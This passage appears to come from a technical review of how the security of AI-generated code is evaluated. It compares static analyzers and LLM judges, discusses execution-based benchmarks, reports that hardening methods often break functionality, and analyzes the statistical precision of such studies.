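CodeQL's rules are incomplete even for known classes of vulnerability. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study of code from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of the samples and manual inspection found it in 74%. Peng and colleagues describe a CodeQL rule for code that checks web addresses. The rule catches two insecure checks but misses two others that differ only slightly, so CodeQL's results can change under the kind of small edits used in the rewriting test. The rule also flags a secure check.

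*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025), later retitled *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, provides the most useful comparison of judges. Dai, Xu and Tao inspected a sample of programs by hand, all written by a Mistral model with SVEN, and compared their verdicts with those of three static analyzers and two language models. The published counts cover 42 programs, half of them vulnerable.

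| Judge | Vulnerable programs flagged, out of 21 | Safe programs flagged, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL's warnings were all correct, but it missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. Llama caught all 21, but only because it flagged every program. The sample is small and comes from one model, but an evaluation that used either tool as the judge would have given almost no evidence of whether the training worked.

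A language model used as a judge doesn't need a rule for every class of flaw, so it could in principle notice a new one. But it may share the blind spots of the model it is grading. Log injection is a plausible example, since almost every model that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested leaves it in its code. Those models might still catch it as judges, because models often recognize flaws that they write. Damie and colleagues object on principle to using language models as judges, because such a benchmark is meant to test whether language models are reliable about security.

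Newer models also disagree with the usual labels. In *JevVibe*, Rezvani, Behrouzi and Sadeghi (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Sol 1,916 vulnerable snippets from CyberSecEval and a list of 50 CWEs. The model ranked the benchmark's CWE first for 49.5% of the snippets and in the top five for 81.4%. Some of these disagreements probably come from overlapping CWEs or bad labels. When Peng and colleagues reran the analyzer behind CyberSecEval, they report that it still flagged only 562 of the 1,916 snippets, partly because many are incomplete.

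### Tests that run the code

Other benchmarks run each program and check what happens, so the result doesn't depend on how the model wrote it. CWEval has 119 tasks covering 31 CWEs in five languages. Depending on the task, its security tests check the program's output, running time or memory use, or whether it leaves data intact. *BaxBench* (2025) asks for complete web back ends and attacks the ones that work. Its 392 tasks pair 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. *SeCodePLT* (2024), also spelled SecCodePLT, runs code to test its security too. According to *aiXamine* (2025), each task has one test for function and another for security, but Dai and colleagues found that nearly half the tasks lacked test cases, and had a language model write an average of 7.5 functional tests per task.

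Whoever writes such a test still needs to know the attack. Peng and colleagues designed their tasks from CWE documentation and wrote a secure solution and at least one insecure solution for each. They accepted a task only if the insecure solution worked but failed a security test. *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024) describes a similar procedure for CodeSecEval, in which researchers revised each task until the secure version passed every test and the insecure one failed at least one security test. Nobody could do this for an undescribed class of vulnerability, because there would be no insecure version to write.

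Tests that look for a general effect are a partial exception. For some C tasks, CWEval uses a tool that reports any access outside a program's memory, and for others it sets a time limit. Such a test could catch a flaw that its designers had not anticipated if one of the test inputs triggered it. It would work for a new kind of memory error but not for prompt injection or dependency confusion, which don't make a program crash or slow down.

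CodeGuard+ lies between the two approaches. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* reports that it has 91 prompts covering 34 CWEs. A good score means that the code works and matches none of the bad patterns a static analyzer checks for.

### Gains that disappear when the code has to work

Until recently, most researchers tested whether code was secure on one set of tasks and whether it worked on another. With this setup, a model that learned to leave out risky operations would seem to generalize to every held-out weakness, because omitted code has no vulnerabilities and researchers didn't check whether the code worked on the security tasks.

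Dai and colleagues found that methods for making generated code more secure often remove the risky code and leave a program that doesn't work. They applied SVEN, SafeCoder, PromSec and the constrained decoding introduced with CodeGuard+, which steers a model's choice of tokens toward secure code, to two collections of more than 1,100 Python tasks each. They scored every program for both security and function. With DeepSeek-Coder on BigCodeBench, a test of practical programming, SVEN turned 69 working but insecure programs into programs that raised no security warning but no longer worked. It had removed the risky code in about three-quarters of them. SafeCoder broke 20 programs in this way and had removed the risky code in 60% of them, while PromSec broke 63 and had removed it in 92%. In one case, constrained decoding left only the imports and the first line of the function.

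The methods also broke programs that were already secure and correct. On BigCodeBench, SafeCoder broke 84% of such programs originally written by Mistral and 21% of those by Qwen2.5-Coder.

Whether a method appears to help can depend entirely on the measure. The table shows Dai and colleagues' results on BigCodeBench for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model for which PromSec reported its main results.

| Measure | GPT-3.5-Turbo | With PromSec |
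|---|---|---|
| No warning from CodeQL | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| No warning from Bearer | 64.5% | 73.3% |
| No warning from Bandit | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| Passes all functional tests | 50.8% | 31.7% |
| Passes all functional tests with no warning from any analyzer | 32.2% | 24.5% |

PromSec raised scores by about 9 points on both Bearer and Bandit, but not on CodeQL, where the original model already scored 99%. When programs had to pass all three analyzers and also work, PromSec lowered the score by almost 8 points. With GPT-4o, this combined score fell by only 2 points, from 37.7% to 35.6%. PromSec changes prompts rather than the model, but SVEN and SafeCoder also lowered the combined score for the open models on BigCodeBench.

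Constrained decoding was the one exception on this measure, with clear gains for CodeLlama and Mistral. It had an unusual advantage because Dai and colleagues chose its instructions based on weaknesses the analyzers had already found in the original model's code. Results on the second collection, an extended version of SeCodePLT, are less informative because even GPT-4o passed all the functional tests on only 8.7% of the tasks, which left little working code to check for improvement.

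Other studies found similar drops. The position paper by Tessa and colleagues cites a result on CodeGuard+ in which 71.9% of SVEN's programs counted as secure, but only 29.1% were secure and also worked. In their experimental study, Tessa and colleagues report that CodeQL passed 64.8% of SafeCoder's output on CodeSecEval, while tests found just 3.0% both secure and working. They did not test the models before SafeCoder's training, so these figures cannot show whether the training helped or hurt. The results are also inconsistent, because SafeCoder scores 10.2% on a stricter measure that should require passing the same tests and getting every other judge's approval, and so should give a score no higher than 3.0%.

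A model can learn something about security even if its combined score falls. On CWEval, SafeCoder training reduced CodeLlama-7B's share of programs that were both working and secure from 13.8% to 7.4%. But the share that worked at all fell from 30.8% to 15.4%, so the secure share of working programs rose slightly, from about 45% to 48%. A developer would prefer the original model, but assessing judgment requires both the combined score and the secure share of working programs. The 3-point rise in the latter could be due to chance.

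### How precise the results are

Suppose a model attempts 42 held-out tasks once each, the number of unseen tasks in the RESCUE study, and passes about half. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary by chance, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{42}} \approx 0.077$$

where $p$ is the pass rate and $n$ is the number of tasks. That is 7.7 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval would extend about 15 points on either side of the score. For the difference between two such scores from separate sets of tasks, the standard error would be about 11 points. RESCUE's average gain on unseen weaknesses was 3.9 points, and SafeCoder's on held-out weaknesses was less than 2. A study this simple could not distinguish either from zero.

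Most studies are more precise than this, because they sample each task several times and test both versions of a model on the same tasks. How much repeated sampling helps depends on where the variation comes from. With $k$ attempts per task,

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{nk}$$

Here $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between tasks, which differ in difficulty, and $\sigma_W^2$ is the average variance between attempts at the same task. If the model had a 50% chance of passing each task, 100 attempts at each would reduce the standard error from 7.7 points to about 0.8. If it always passed half of the tasks and always failed the other half, more attempts would not reduce the standard error at all. Real models fall in between. SVEN and SafeCoder sample each scenario many times, so they measure performance on those scenarios fairly precisely, but they estimate performance on other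 scenarios less precisely.

Using the same tasks before and after training removes much of the variation between tasks. Suppose training turns four of the 42 tasks from failures into passes and two from passes into failures. The net gain is two tasks, or 4.8 points, with a standard error of 5.8 points. If training had fixed two tasks and broken none, the gain would be the same but the standard error would be 3.3 points. This is a good reason to report both fixes and new failures, as Rezvani and colleagues do for their repair system, which also made some secure programs insecure.

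Santos de Moura and colleagues combined both improvements by having every model attempt each of the same tasks 100 times. They measured how the share of working but insecure programs changed between a company's first and newest flagship models. Moonshot's drop of 3.7 points was statistically significant (p = 0.015), while Google's drop of 2.7 points was not (p = 0.486). These p-values imply standard errors of roughly 1.5 and 4 points. A careful study can therefore detect a change of a few points if results on most tasks move in the same direction, though a test restricted to held-out weaknesses would have fewer tasks.

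Similar tasks also make a benchmark's results less precise than the same number of independent tasks would. If BaxBench's 392 tasks were independent, a pass rate of 50% with one attempt at each would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If a model instead got the same result on a scenario in all 14 frameworks, there would be only 28 independent results, and the standard error would be 9.4 points. The true standard error lies somewhere between. CWEval's translated tasks have the same problem, and Santos de Moura and colleagues' analysis appears to treat each translation as a separate task.

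### Why a test on a novel class is rare

Researchers can write a test for a vulnerability class only after someone has described it, because until then nobody knows which programs are vulnerable. Once the description enters a model's training data, the class is no longer new to that model, so researchers can use the test to measure how models handle new classes only until developers collect the data for the next model.

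Benchmarks built from the CWE catalog usually arrive too late to test whether a model avoids a new class of vulnerability, because new classes often go years without an entry. Damie and colleagues designed TOSSS to add newly reported vulnerabilities automatically, so it can be updated much faster. But each addition still requires a CVE record and a published fix, and new records rarely describe a new class.

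Researchers can test an older model, such as GPT-4o for the flaws specific to MCP, but they would learn little about current models, which are much better at programming. If the class of vulnerability depends on a new technology, the older model also needs an explanation of that technology to complete the task, and a thorough explanation may reveal the assumption that an attacker could break.

There are also too few classes to test. Tasks about one class share a cause, so even 100 tasks on prompt injection would show how a model handles prompt injection rather than new classes in general. Each class therefore counts as roughly one observation of how a model handles new classes. Even if all nine of the famous classes that appeared between 1998 and 2022 were new to a model, and it handled about half of them correctly, the standard error of its success rate would be about 17 percentage points.
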